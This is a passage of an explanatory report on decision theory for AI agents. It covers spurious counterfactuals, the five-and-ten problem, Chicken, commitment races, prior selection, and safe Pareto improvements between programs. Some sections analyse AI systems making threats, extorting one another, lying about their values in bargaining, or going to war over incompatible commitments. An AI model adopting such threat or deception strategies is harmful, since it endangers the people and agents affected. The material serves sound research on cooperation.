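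That is a reasonable way to use a model, but it makes cooperation depend on how each agent draws the graph, which UDT and FDT don't specify. If one agent draws a shared node and the other draws separate nodes, the first cooperates and the second defects. To decide which to draw, each agent has to judge how far the other's move would follow its own, which is what the graph was supposed to show. This is hard even for very close copies. Suppose a machine copies an agent but leaves out a random 0.001% of its neurons. Nobody has a general method for calculating how likely the copy is to cooperate if the original does.

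In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, between researchers connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Open Philanthropy, Demski describes FDT as an umbrella term for a style of decision theory. Only some versions are updateless. If the term is used this broadly, the 2022 argument counts against a version that intervenes on finely divided algorithms, but it may not apply to other versions.

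Schwarz suggests replacing the logical counterfactual, which requires supposing a mathematical falsehood, with the supposition that the agent is the kind who would choose the act. This is an ordinary possibility, since some agents do choose it. But the near-copies would still need to know whether, if the agent in one room were a different kind, the agent in the other would be too.

### False reasons to defect

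Even exact copies can defect on each other if they reason about the wrong conditionals. A false statement implies everything, so a proof-searching UDT agent that can prove what it will do may also prove absurd claims about what would happen if it acted differently. Researchers call these claims spurious counterfactuals.

The standard example is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent with full access to its own source code can take $5 or $10 and takes the $5. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) works out when this happens. For each act, the paper's agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order until it finds one that PA proves would result from the act. It then picks the act with the highest payoff it has found. The agent knows its own search order and can use an imaginary device to check whether a given statement has a proof.

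Apply this to two copies in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the agent tests a payoff of 1 first for defecting and a payoff of 0 first for cooperating. The reasoning goes wrong as follows:

1. PA proves that if the agent defects, it gets 1, because its copy will defect too.
2. Suppose PA also proves that the agent defects. Then PA proves that it doesn't cooperate, and therefore that if it cooperates, it gets 0.
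3. The agent tests 0 first for cooperating, finds this proof and looks no further. It compares 1 with 0 and defects.
4. So if PA proves that the agent defects, the agent defects. PA can verify this, and by Löb's theorem PA therefore proves that the agent defects.

Since PA proves only true statements, both copies do defect, and each gets 1. There is also a proof that cooperating brings 2, but the agent stops searching before finding it. The copies defect because the agent's conditionals do not describe what would happen if it chose differently. Dissimilarity and unequal computing power are not the cause, since the copies have identical code and each knows it.

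Benson-Tilsen proves that the agent's choice depends only on each act's true payoff and the first payoff the agent tests for that act. With two acts and no ties, the agent picks the worse act when that act's true payoff and first-tested payoff are both higher than the better act's first-tested payoff. In the example, the true payoff and first-tested payoff for defecting are both 1, and the first-tested payoff for cooperating is 0, so the agent defects. If it tested 3 first for cooperating, it would cooperate.

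An agent that doesn't yet know the true payoffs can't tell which order is safe for a particular game. Benson-Tilsen shows that the agent is guaranteed to choose the best available act only if it starts the search for every act with a payoff at least as high as any possible outcome. The algorithm described earlier does this because it searches from the best payoff to the worst. If PA is sound, it can't prove that such an agent won't perform a given act, so the agent finds only the true payoffs and cooperates with its copy.

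Nesov had proposed an equivalent rule, known as "playing chicken with the universe". Before the agent compares payoffs, it looks for a proof that it won't perform some act, and if it finds one, it immediately performs that act. Doing so would make its axioms wrong, so an agent with sound axioms can't prove in advance what it won't do.

Benson-Tilsen isn't fully satisfied with this, since the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself. He also leaves open whether a UDT agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. His result covers only agents that choose one act in a known deterministic world where PA can prove what each act leads to. Agents that use probabilities have a related problem, because they have to condition on acts to which they may assign probability 0. They could try a similar rule and immediately perform any act that has probability 0, but in one mathematical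 framework this might guarantee only that each act has an infinitesimal probability, which is greater than 0 but smaller than any positive real number.

### A prisoner's dilemma with a troll

Demski's policy-selection agent avoids the five-and-ten problem because it sometimes tries a random policy. If it otherwise never took the $10, it would eventually learn from its experiments that the $10 is worth taking. But experiments can create a similar problem, as in Troll Bridge, where a troll blows up a bridge if and only if the agent crosses as an experiment. The agent gets 5 for staying put, 10 for crossing on purpose, and 0 for crossing as an experiment.

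The payoffs have the same order as in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who cooperates only if the agent cooperates on purpose. There, defecting brings 1, deliberate cooperation brings 2, and experimental cooperation brings 0. Suppose the agent can prove that cooperating leads to 0. Then it cooperates only as an experiment, and gets 0. So if the claim is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem the agent can prove it without that assumption. The agent then defects except when experimenting, and each experiment appears to confirm that cooperating is a mistake.

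Demski argued that choosing a policy earlier only delays this, because an agent whose early thinking time keeps growing will eventually find the proof. He said he hadn't checked the argument in detail. Paul Christiano doubted it and asked what would happen if the inductor's most influential trader strongly favoured crossing. Demski expected the trader to go broke once the proof appeared, but agreed that somebody should check. Even if he is right, an opponent that punishes experiments is unusual and need not be another UDT agent.

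### Do these cases refute UDT?

None of these examples refutes the instruction to choose the policy with the highest expected utility under a fixed prior. That instruction assumes a value for U(w, π), the utility a policy would bring in each possible world. If the agents had the right values, the fast agent would match, exact copies would cooperate, and near-copies would cooperate whenever their moves were linked closely enough. Each failure comes from how the agents calculate U. The fast agent fixes its opponent's output too soon, FDT agents with different shortcuts cut the link between their algorithms, and agents that search for proofs in a bad order rely on vacuously true conditionals.

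A defender of UDT can therefore reject the faulty calculations and keep the theory. But someone who claims that UDT agents reach Pareto-optimal outcomes has to specify the calculation, because it determines whether the agents cooperate. The known repairs don't yet combine into one theory that avoids every failure. For example, searching from the best payoff down protects a proof-based agent from spurious counterfactuals, but the agent in the second version of *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* searches this way and still takes both boxes.

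Each repair also requires that the agent not know something. The fast agent must choose before it knows its opponent's move, near-copies that condition must not yet know what their theory recommends, and a proof-searching agent must be unable to prove what it won't do. Benson-Tilsen saw his result as slight evidence that agents who know every logical consequence of their beliefs may have to restrict their self-knowledge. He therefore also saw it as a reason to study agents who are uncertain about logic.

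Demski doubts that there is one correct account of what would happen if an agent chose differently. Someone designing an agent can imagine putting different programs into the same problem and comparing the results, but the agent is already inside the problem and its program is fixed. The more computing power it uses to examine the problem, the less seems to depend on its choice. Demski thinks some of these views match our intuitions better than others, but that none is uniquely correct. Two UDT agents may therefore choose their policies from different views of the same game, and one may treat a move as settled while the other still hopes to influence it.

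## What happens when several outcomes are Pareto optimal?

Even if somebody repaired all these calculations so that any two UDT agents cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, the agents could still get into wasteful conflicts in other games, because the prisoner's dilemma is unusually easy to agree about. Both players have the same options and payoffs, and mutual cooperation is the only Pareto optimal outcome that gives them equal payoffs. They can therefore settle on it once each can make its cooperation depend on the other's.

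The 2023 forum post *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* calls this a collective action problem. In a bargaining problem, the agents want different Pareto-optimal outcomes. Even the prisoner's dilemma becomes a bargaining problem if programs can randomise. One of the program equilibria described earlier, which gives Row 1.5 and Column 2.25, is Pareto optimal, but Row has a reason to hold out for a better deal.

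### Chicken

Chicken is one of the simplest bargaining problems. In this version, the drivers choose at the same time whether to swerve or dare. The row player's payoff comes first:

| | Other swerves | Other dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **Dare** | 4, 1 | −7, −7 |

Every outcome except the crash is Pareto optimal, and each driver most wants to be the only one who dares. A driver who commits to daring gets 4 if the other driver knows about it, because the other driver's best reply is to swerve. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, where a player gains nothing by committing to defect because the other player's best reply is to defect too.

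If the other driver dares with probability p, swerving is worth 2 − p and daring is worth 4 − 11p, so daring is better if p is below one fifth. Suppose two separately built UDT agents must each choose a policy without knowing the other's, and each assigns a 10% chance to the other daring. Each values daring at 2.9 and swerving at 1.9, so both commit to daring. They crash and get −7 each, the worst outcome in the game, even though each agent's commitment was best under its own prior.

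Seeing the other car coming doesn't help them, just as it didn't help Alice when she met a crazy driver in the earlier version of Chicken. Here, though, both drivers are following UDT, and each has underestimated how likely the other is to dare. According to *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, two updateless agents both avoid using knowledge of each other's demands because doing so would weaken their bargaining positions. They are therefore back to choosing simultaneously.

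More accurate priors would not prevent every crash. Suppose the drivers' choices are uncorrelated and everyone knows what fraction of drivers dare. When that fraction is below one fifth, daring has the higher average payoff, so more drivers dare, and when it is above one fifth, some stop. At one fifth, both choices yield 1.8 on average, less than the 2 that everyone would get if they all swerved. Drivers would still crash in 4% of meetings.

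Dividing a sum of money raises the same difficulty, with more outcomes to disagree about. In the earlier game where two players write down numbers from 0 to 10, all eleven pairs of demands that add up to $10 are Pareto optimal. A player who is 90% sure that the other will write 3 or less expects at least $6.30 from writing 7, but at most $5 from writing 5. If both players think this, both write 7 and get nothing.

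### Commitment races

If an agent can get 4 by committing before its opponent does, both agents have a reason to commit quickly. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes how this can go wrong for agents he calls consequentialists, which choose acts only by their expected consequences and don't care whether someone created their present options by behaving badly in the past. Such agents threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats. The one that commits first can therefore largely control what the other does.

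Committing "first" here means committing before learning about the other agent's commitment, regardless of clock time. An agent can learn about that commitment just by reasoning. If it works out that its opponent will dare, and only then decides what to do, it will swerve and get 1, which is worse than it would have done by not thinking about its opponent at all.

According to Kokotajlo, becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once, so consequentialists have a strong incentive to do it as soon as possible. But an agent that hurries has had little time to think about game theory or what other programs will do. Choosing a policy early helped both the fast and the slow agent in the prisoner's dilemma, but in Chicken an early commitment to daring helps one agent and hurts the other, and if both commit to daring, they crash.

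Even agents that only want to protect themselves can get into such a conflict. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems commit early to punishing anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than one's share under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains. The other defines bullying by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have got. When they meet years later, they go to war.

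The two standards can clash. Suppose two agents are dividing ten litres of fuel, and each litre is worth one unit to whoever uses it. Agent A can use all ten litres, but agent B's tank holds only five. The Nash solution gives each of them five litres. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 6⅔ litres and B 3⅓, which is two thirds of the most that each could use. If A commits to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, their demands add up to 11⅔ litres. Each sincerely considers its own demand fair and the other's too high.

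Agents would do better as a group if they all thought longer before committing, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the others. Kokotajlo claims only that a disaster would be bad enough to deserve more attention, not that it is the likely result.

### Can agents avoid the race?

Some people reply that an updateless agent doesn't need to rush into commitments, because it can wait until a decision arises and then do what a wiser version of its earlier self would have committed to. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* accepts that this might prevent careless commitments, such as those of an agent that had never heard of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. But the wiser version would still want its demand not to depend on the other agent's demand, so two such agents can still make incompatible demands.

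Another reply is that a commitment has no effect on someone who doesn't know about it. Throwing away your steering wheel won't influence a driver who is wearing a blindfold. But a blindfolded driver has to rely on his prior, and with the payoffs above he dares if he thinks the other driver's chance of daring is below one fifth, so two blindfolded drivers who both think this will crash. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, similarly argued that an agent can avoid being influenced by not simulating its opponent until it has committed. Within a week, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument. The post now claims only that its proposal could stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster.

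Agents could also attach conditions to their commitments. For example, a driver might commit to daring unless it meets someone who has already made a certain other commitment. Choosing the exceptions is difficult. An agent that thinks about them may realise that some opponents will threaten it whatever it does, and making an exception for those opponents would mean giving in to them.

An agent might do better to base its choice on how the other agent came to commit, which Kokotajlo's consequentialists ignore. A driver could swerve for a truck whose steering has failed, but dare against someone who threw away his steering wheel because he expected others to swerve. If other drivers can predict this policy, they gain nothing by throwing away their steering wheels. One forum commenter applied the idea to choosing a decision theory. If Alice's theory leads her to swerve whenever she works out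 that Bob's theory leads him to dare, Bob should choose such a theory and make this as obvious as possible. If Alice's theory instead leads her to treat Bob best when his theory visibly leads him to do his part in an outcome she considers good for both, he should choose a theory that leads him to do his part.

This policy can do badly when it fails to deter someone. Suppose that every opponent would exploit a driver who always gives way, so that such a driver gets 1. If the driver refuses to give way to exploiters, a fraction u of them dare anyway, and the driver gets −7. The rest swerve, and the driver then swerves too and gets 2. Its average payoff is 2(1 − u) − 7u = 2 − 9u, so refusing is better only if u is below one ninth. Opponents might dare anyway because they committed before learning about the policy. Alice also has to think about Bob's theory to find out whether he is doing his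 part, and agents in a commitment race have a reason to avoid such thinking.

Similar agents may have a further reason to slow down. A 2009 forum comment pointed out that if an agent's choice is correlated with its opponents' choices, deciding to think less may mean that its opponents think less too. An agent that accounted for this would compare everyone rushing with everyone waiting. But its estimate of the correlation would again depend on how similar it thinks the agents are.

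Dai, who has thought about the problem on and off since 2009, has said he isn't sure a good solution exists even in theory. He thinks agents may simply compete to make the cleverest commitments they can as quickly as they can, perhaps with some trading and cooperation.

### A rock does better than the theory

Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematics of learning agents, has argued that no decision theory can get the ideal result in every game. Suppose a rock is rolling down the road towards a driver. The rock can't respond to anything, so the driver should swerve under any sane theory. Call one such theory X.

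Suppose two drivers both use X. If X always leads to a unique outcome, that outcome has to treat the drivers alike, since nothing distinguishes them. With the payoffs above, the best they can do is toss a shared coin to decide who dares, which is worth (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 to each. If they have no coin, Kosoy thinks they can always find a substitute, such as whether the number of the round is odd or even. But if we give a rock the same payoffs as a driver, it gets 4 against a driver using X, while a second driver using X would get at most 2.5.

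The outcome between X and the rock is Pareto optimal, since any outcome that is better for the driver gives the rock less than 4. So the argument shows that X gives others a reason to behave like rocks, not that X is wasteful. If two agents both behave like rocks, they get −7 each.

Dai objected that a rock isn't a decision theory, so the example doesn't show that anyone should prefer a rival theory to UDT. This objection fairly limits the argument, but an agent can install a program that always dares, and if X treats that agent like a rock, the agent will also get 4. A defender of X could add the earlier condition, so that X swerves only for things that didn't become rocks in order to exploit people. X would then have to tell exploiters from other rocks, and would crash into any exploiter it failed to deter.

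Kosoy concludes that the outcome has to depend on the agents' priors as well as the theory, and that no prior is best against every opponent. In infra-Bayesian haggling, Kosoy's model of bargaining, agents lower their demands over time at a pace that can depend on their priors. So even when two agents apply UDT perfectly, their priors may have to determine which of them gets the better outcome.

### Different equilibria, different priors

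In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, Clifton (2020) explains how individually well-designed agents can do badly together. He considers developers who build AI systems to act for them, and treats each developer's choice of system as a move in a game. Ideally, the systems would produce a result that all the developers consider fair, and no developer could gain by switching designs. Many combinations of designs may satisfy both conditions, but designs from different combinations may not work well together.

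This equilibrium selection problem arises in repeated Chicken. Suppose that in one population, northbound drivers dare in odd-numbered rounds and southbound drivers dare in even-numbered ones. A second population has the opposite convention. Drivers within either population average 2.5 each, and nobody gains by breaking the convention alone. If a northbound driver from the first population meets a southbound driver from the second, both dare in every odd round and both swerve in every even one, so they average (−7 + 2)/2 = −2.5 each. Each driver follows a rule that is optimal among the drivers they expected to meet, and the two rules are equally fair.

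If the drivers also punish anyone who breaks their convention, the result could be worse. Clifton warns that two teams might each train AI systems to behave fairly among themselves, yet a meeting between systems from different teams could still end in disaster.

The prior selection problem arises when agents have different beliefs about one another. In Clifton's example, an agent called Threatener uses a threat to demand resources from another called Target. Target doesn't know whether Threatener has committed to carrying out the threat. Suppose Target would lose 20 by giving in and 100 if the threat were carried out. Target gives in if it thinks the probability that Threatener is committed is above 0.2. Threatener doesn't want to carry out the threat, so it commits and makes the demand only if it expects Target to give in.

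If Target's probability is 0.1 but Threatener believes it is 0.3, Threatener makes the demand, Target refuses, and Threatener carries out the threat. Both are worse off than if Threatener had made no demand. If both used the same probability and knew it, Threatener could predict the refusal and would not make the demand. Under these assumptions, a common prior prevents threats from being carried out, but it doesn't prevent successful extortion, since Target pays whenever the common probability is above 0.2.

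The agents can't easily fix this by exchanging probabilities, since Target has a reason to understate how seriously it takes the threat. Clifton suggests that developers could agree beforehand on a way to derive a shared probability from evidence both sides have seen. They could also coordinate on the agents' designs or build a single agent together.

Observation may not make the agents' beliefs agree either. Clifton writes in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* that conflicts can start because one side wrongly thinks the other is bluffing, and that such mistakes can be hard to correct because several models of the other side can fit the same data. Even conclusive evidence may not help UDT agents, since they keep their original priors.

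One commenter thought that talk of priors and equilibria obscured the simpler problem that an agent often doesn't know who its partner is. Clifton answered that developers can coordinate to make sure their agents do know. The commenter replied that developers who could coordinate that closely might as well build one agent. But developers may be able to agree on a few important matters, such as how to handle threats, without agreeing on everything.

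### Refusing an unfair offer

An agent may also choose an inefficient outcome. Suppose two agents can share the gains from a deal, and one thinks a fair deal would give each of them 10. The other offers a deal that gives itself 15 and the first agent 4. Refusing would leave the first agent with nothing, but an agent known to accept such offers will get more of them.

Udell (2022), in *Abadarian Trades*, recommends that the agent accept unfair offers with a probability low enough to make them unprofitable. A commenter, Tom Shlomi, gave the rule. If the fair deal would give the other side Y and it demands a larger amount Y′, the agent accepts with a probability slightly below Y/Y′. In this example, 10/15 is two thirds, so the agent might accept 66% of the time:

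| | Fair deal | Unfair offer, always accepted | Unfair offer, accepted 66% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The side making the offer | 10 | 15 | 9.9 |
| The side receiving it | 10 | 4 | 2.64 |
| Chance that the deal fails | 0% | 0% | 34% |

The side making the offer now does slightly better by proposing the fair deal. But if it makes the unfair offer anyway, the agent refuses about a third of the time, knowing that each refusal is wasteful because both sides get nothing.

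Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how other agents respond. Suppose a fraction v of them demand 15 regardless and the rest propose whatever gives them the highest payoff. An agent that always accepts gets 4 from everyone, while one that follows the rule averages 10(1 − v) + 2.64v, so the rule is better unless more than about 81% of the others are stubborn. In Chicken, refusing to give way failed if just over one ninth of opponents were stubborn. The rule works against a larger share of stubborn opponents because the agent loses only 4 when a deal fails and still accepts most unfair offers.

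Udell presented the rule as a way to prevent commitment races, but the commenter Dagon objected that it is only an attempt to win them. If the other side has already committed to a different split, the agent rejects some trades that would have benefited it. Kokotajlo asked how the agent would know what an offer is worth to the other side. If the other side convinces it that the 15 is worth only 11, the agent accepts with a probability just under 10/11, so the unfair offer brings the other side more than 13 on average. Shlomi agreed that lying about values is a serious problem. He cited a theorem that any bargaining method immune to such lies amounts to a lottery between letting one party dictate the outcome and restricting the choice to two outcomes.

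Yudkowsky had earlier proposed a related method for agents that honestly disagree about fairness. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, two agents play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They get 12 each if both always cooperate and 8 each if both always defect. One agent thinks (12, 12) is fair, while the other thinks (11, 13) is, with 13 for itself. If the first agent accepted (11, 13), it would reward the other for having a self-serving idea of fairness. Yudkowsky suggests that they could settle on something like (10, 11). Each agent then gets less than it would have under the other's standard (11 for the first agent, 12 for the second), so neither gains from its own standard, but both still do better than the 8 they would get from mutual defection.

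This outcome is deliberately not Pareto optimal. In the comments, Stuart Armstrong proposed that each agent's standard should determine only what the other receives, which gives (11, 12) and is better for both. But the second agent would then get 12 however little it allowed the first. Under Yudkowsky's method, an agent gets less with each step it takes towards a more self-serving standard. *Cooperative Oracles* formalizes his idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited.

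Yudkowsky thinks that sufficiently smart agents will use some such method and so give nobody a reason to race. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that this is less certain. The fair agent refuses to let its policy depend on the other agent's demand, because it doesn't want to be exploited, and the other agent may refuse for the same reason. The other agent could even punish the fair agent for its standard of fairness and expect it to change. An agent might also decline to use Yudkowsky's method because making disagreement less harmful could encourage the other side to demand more. According to the post, extreme demands should still be less common than fair ones, since more agents accept fair ones, but there is no guarantee that every powerful agent will find extreme demands too risky.

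### Efficient in advance and efficient in fact

A pair of policies can also be Pareto optimal, based on what the agents expect before they play rather than on the outcome. A pair is Pareto optimal in advance if no other available pair gives one agent a higher expected utility under its own prior without giving the other a lower one. Meeting this condition is neither sufficient nor necessary for avoiding a wasteful outcome.

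Mutual swerving in Chicken is Pareto optimal as an outcome, because it gives each driver 2 and every other outcome gives at least one driver less. But if the drivers can toss a shared coin to decide who dares, each expects a payoff of 2.5, so a policy of always swerving is inefficient when judged in advance.

The two drivers who crashed are in the opposite position. Each expected 2.9 from committing to daring. Their payoffs never add up to more than 5, so no agreement that simply fixes who dares, even by a coin toss, could give both of them 2.9. Neither was willing to give up its commitment for the 2.5 it could expect from a coin toss. By their own expectations, no such agreement would have made one driver better off without making the other worse off, yet each got −7. Their expectations could not both come true, because each assumed that the other would probably swerve.

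Smart agents may therefore fight even though a fight always leaves both sides worse off than some peaceful settlement would have, because each may have good reason to risk it. Private information can also lead to a fight. Two sides might agree to divide what is in dispute according to their chances of winning, but each may suspect the other of exaggerating its strength and have no way to check.

The claim that UDT agents reach Pareto-optimal outcomes is most plausible when it concerns expectations under a shared prior and the agents can choose their policies together. Separately built agents have neither advantage. Even so, the two drivers could have done better without giving up their demands by agreeing to dare as planned but toss a coin whenever they would otherwise have crashed. Each would then have expected 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 3.85 instead of 2.9, assuming the agreement made neither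 more likely to dare. Game theorists call this kind of change a safe Pareto improvement.

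## Can better strategies or learning rules secure Pareto-optimal outcomes?

An agreement to toss a coin instead of crashing helps both drivers only if it doesn't change how they drive. With the payoffs used earlier, a driver who knows that a coin toss will replace any crash does better by daring, whatever the other driver does. Daring gets her 4 if the other swerves and 2.5 if the other dares, while swerving would get her only 2 and 1. Both drivers would therefore always dare and end up tossing the coin. A driver who could otherwise have dared while the other swerved would then average 2.5 instead of 4. To be safe, an improvement has to make conflict less harmful without changing who gives way.

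### Replacing a war with something harmless

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) considers players who each delegate a game to a representative. The players trust their representatives' judgement but can't predict their choices. In the paper's main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each country's representative chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. Raising an army is better whatever the other side does, because a country with an army can invade one without. So both representatives will raise armies, and if both also demand the desert, there will be a war.

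Suppose the payoffs are as follows when both countries have armies, with Aliceland's payoff first:

| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −5, −5 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither country has an army, the payoffs are the same, except that when both make demands, the result is a stand-off worth 1 to each instead of a war.

The countries can instruct their representatives not to raise armies and to treat a stand-off as though it were worth −5 to each side. The representatives then face exactly the numbers in the table, so they should make the same choices as before. If both would have demanded the desert with armies, both now demand it without armies, and each country gets 1 instead of −5. Nothing changes in the other three cases.

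The second part of the instruction matters as much as the first. If the representatives valued a stand-off at its true worth of 1, each would gain one unit more by demanding than by refraining, whatever the other did. Both would always demand, and each country would always get 1, so Aliceland would lose out whenever it would otherwise have got 2.

Each country must also make its instruction conditional on the other giving the same one. Otherwise, one could raise an army and invade the other.

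Write Π(G) for the outcome the representatives reach in a game G, which may be uncertain. Let G′ be a version of G with fewer strategies or different utilities for the representatives. By Oesterheld and Conitzer's definition, G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if

uᵢ(Π(G′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G)) for every player i, with certainty,

where uᵢ is the original player's utility. Nobody needs to estimate how likely a war is.

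Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G exactly when the representatives' play is certain to follow a correspondence that links each outcome of G only to outcomes of G′ that are at least as good for everyone. In the example, the correspondence depends on the assumptions that removing strategies that are always worse doesn't affect how the representatives play, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

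The second assumption is less informative when two games match in several ways. Suppose that in each game, two friends want to meet at either of two equally good cafés. Swapping the cafés' names leaves each game unchanged, so it is unclear which meeting in one game corresponds to which in the other. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) therefore assumes only that at least one of the matchings describes how the representatives play.

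Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that players can reach every safe Pareto improvement in a program equilibrium if each player's default payoff is at least what it could guarantee itself. But under their two assumptions, deciding whether a game has such an improvement is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games.

Many pairs of games can't be compared in this way. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of choosing whether Alice and Bob should play Chicken or receive $5 each. Which option is better depends on how they would play Chicken, so someone who can't predict that can't call either option a safe improvement on the other.

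In some games, one player can make a safe improvement alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that share a resource. The first robot is tempted to steal it, so the second wastes effort guarding it. If the first robot's owner commits it to not stealing, the second robot can stop guarding. The robots must also choose which of two projects to work on, and the owners disagree about which is better. The first owner also adjusts her robot's utilities to match the original game, so that the commitment doesn't affect this choice. She could instead commit the robot to her favourite project and expect the other robot to follow. But if the other owner retaliates against commitments that leave him worse off, she may do better with a change that can't hurt him.

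### The problem of choosing an improvement

A game can have many safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), and the players may disagree about which to adopt. Suppose Aliceland would win a war 70% of the time. It might accept only a lottery that gives it the desert with 70% probability in place of war, while Bobbesia might accept only an even lottery. Both countries would be better off with either lottery than with war, but if each insists on its own, they fight. The players therefore face the original bargaining problem with different options, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call the SPI selection problem.

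*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) partly solves this problem. Its players have beliefs about one another and maximise expected utility, and each submits a program that can read the other player's program. The players only have to be in a "subjective equilibrium", not a Nash equilibrium. This means that each program is the best one given its player's beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong. For example, the two drivers who crashed because each expected the other to swerve were in a subjective equilibrium.

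The paper's example is a scheduling game. Two AI assistants each pick one of three time slots for a meeting, which takes place only if they pick the same one:

| What the assistants pick | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both pick slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both pick slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They pick different slots | 0 | 0 |

Suppose player 1 expects player 2's program to ask for slot 2 but give way to any program that always picks slot 1. Player 1 therefore submits a program that always picks slot 1. If player 2 has the mirror-image belief, player 2 submits a program that always picks slot 2, and both get nothing.

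### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues add programs that can renegotiate. Each one contains a default program, which is whatever the player would otherwise have submitted, and a rule that maps bad outcomes to better ones for both players. It works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it plays its default.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if the two defaults played each other.
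3. If both programs' rules replace that outcome with the same Pareto improvement, it plays its part in the improvement.
4. Otherwise, it plays as its default would against the other default.

In the scheduling game, both rules might replace any mismatch with slot 3, so that each player gets 1 instead of 0. Whatever the defaults are, adding the same rule to both never leaves either player worse off, so the change is a safe Pareto improvement.

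A player might still choose not to add such a rule, because being willing to renegotiate might weaken its bargaining position. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players never do worse by adding one, as long as they are certain that nobody will punish them for it. No punishment means that when two programs fail to renegotiate, each treats the other just as it would treat the other's default.

Even a small chance of being punished for willingness to renegotiate can make it better to refuse. Suppose a driver in Chicken plans to dare and thinks that 10% of the other drivers will dare too. All of those would agree to replace a crash, which is worth −7 to each driver, with an outcome worth 1 to each. By being willing to renegotiate, she gains 8 units in 10% of meetings, or 0.8 on average. But suppose a fraction z of the other drivers would swerve if she were unwilling to renegotiate, but would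 dare and refuse to renegotiate if she were willing. Her willingness then loses her 11 units whenever she meets one of them, because she gets −7 instead of 4. She should therefore refuse to renegotiate if z is above about 7%.

DiGiovanni and colleagues consider such punishment implausible, since a program has no reason to treat another differently merely because it could have renegotiated. But a program might do so to discourage daring, because drivers who can renegotiate have less to fear from a crash. Assuming that opponents won't punish in this way is reasonable for many opponents, but an agent's prior need not satisfy that assumption.

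### A guaranteed minimum

The programs described so far succeed only if both players pick the same improvement. To make agreement easier, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program specify a set of outcomes it would accept in place of the failed default. If the two sets overlap, a fixed rule called a selection function picks an outcome that is Pareto optimal within the overlap. If they don't overlap, both programs play their defaults.

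The players have to use the same selection function, but agreeing on one shouldn't cause another conflict, because players who would reach an outcome under one function can reach it under any other by narrowing their sets to that outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore compare the choice to agreeing on a programming language.

The best outcome that these programs can guarantee is the Pareto meet minimum, which gives each player their lowest payoff among all Pareto-optimal outcomes. In the scheduling game, the Pareto-optimal outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between them. Player 1's lowest payoff among these is 1, in slot 2, and player 2's is also 1, in slot 1. The Pareto meet minimum is therefore (1, 1), the same payoffs as in slot 3.

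Write mᵢ for player i's payoff at this point. If the programs would otherwise reach outcome a, player i adds to its set every outcome b for which

uᵢ(b) ≥ max(mᵢ, uᵢ(a)) and uⱼ(b) = max(mⱼ, uⱼ(a)),

where j is the other player. When the assistants in the scheduling game would otherwise both get 0, player 1 adds every outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1 and itself at least 1, up to its favourite, (3, 1). Player 2 adds every outcome from (1, 1) up to (1, 3). The two additions overlap only at (1, 1), so the players can meet in slot 3 even if neither would accept the other's favourite slot.

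Player 1 loses nothing by adding these outcomes, since each is at least as good for it as what it would have got otherwise. It also offers player 2 no more than 1, so player 2 has no new reason to hold out for a better deal.

The outcomes a player adds must depend on the other player's program. Suppose the programs would otherwise have agreed on an outcome worth 1.5 to player 1 and 0.5 to player 2, and player 2's set also contains (1, 1). If player 1 always accepted (1, 1), the selection function might choose it, and player 1 would lose half a unit. Under the formula, player 1 instead adds outcomes that give it at least 1.5 and give player 2 exactly 1.

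Theorem 3 in the paper concerns any subjective equilibrium in which some player gets less than its payoff at the Pareto meet minimum. If all the players extend their sets in this way, each gets at least that payoff, and each program is still optimal given its player's original beliefs. The theorem requires a stronger assumption about punishment, which is that the other player responds to the extension only by accepting some of the added outcomes too. It also requires the selection function to be "transitive", meaning that if the players add outcomes that are at least as good for everyone as the current selection, the new selection is at least as good for everyone too. Players must know each other's payoffs, read each other's programs perfectly, and submit their programs at the same time.

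Each player only weakly prefers the extended program to the original, so it may be indifferent between them. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that an indifferent player chooses the program that accepts more outcomes. Without this assumption, the players might still choose programs that leave them with nothing.

### What the guarantee is worth

The value of the guarantee varies greatly between games. The table below applies the definition to four games from this report, assuming that players can use lotteries:

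| Game | If coordination fails | Pareto meet minimum | An equal Pareto-optimal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling game | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Chicken | −7, −7 | 1, 1 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Dividing $10 by written demands | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |
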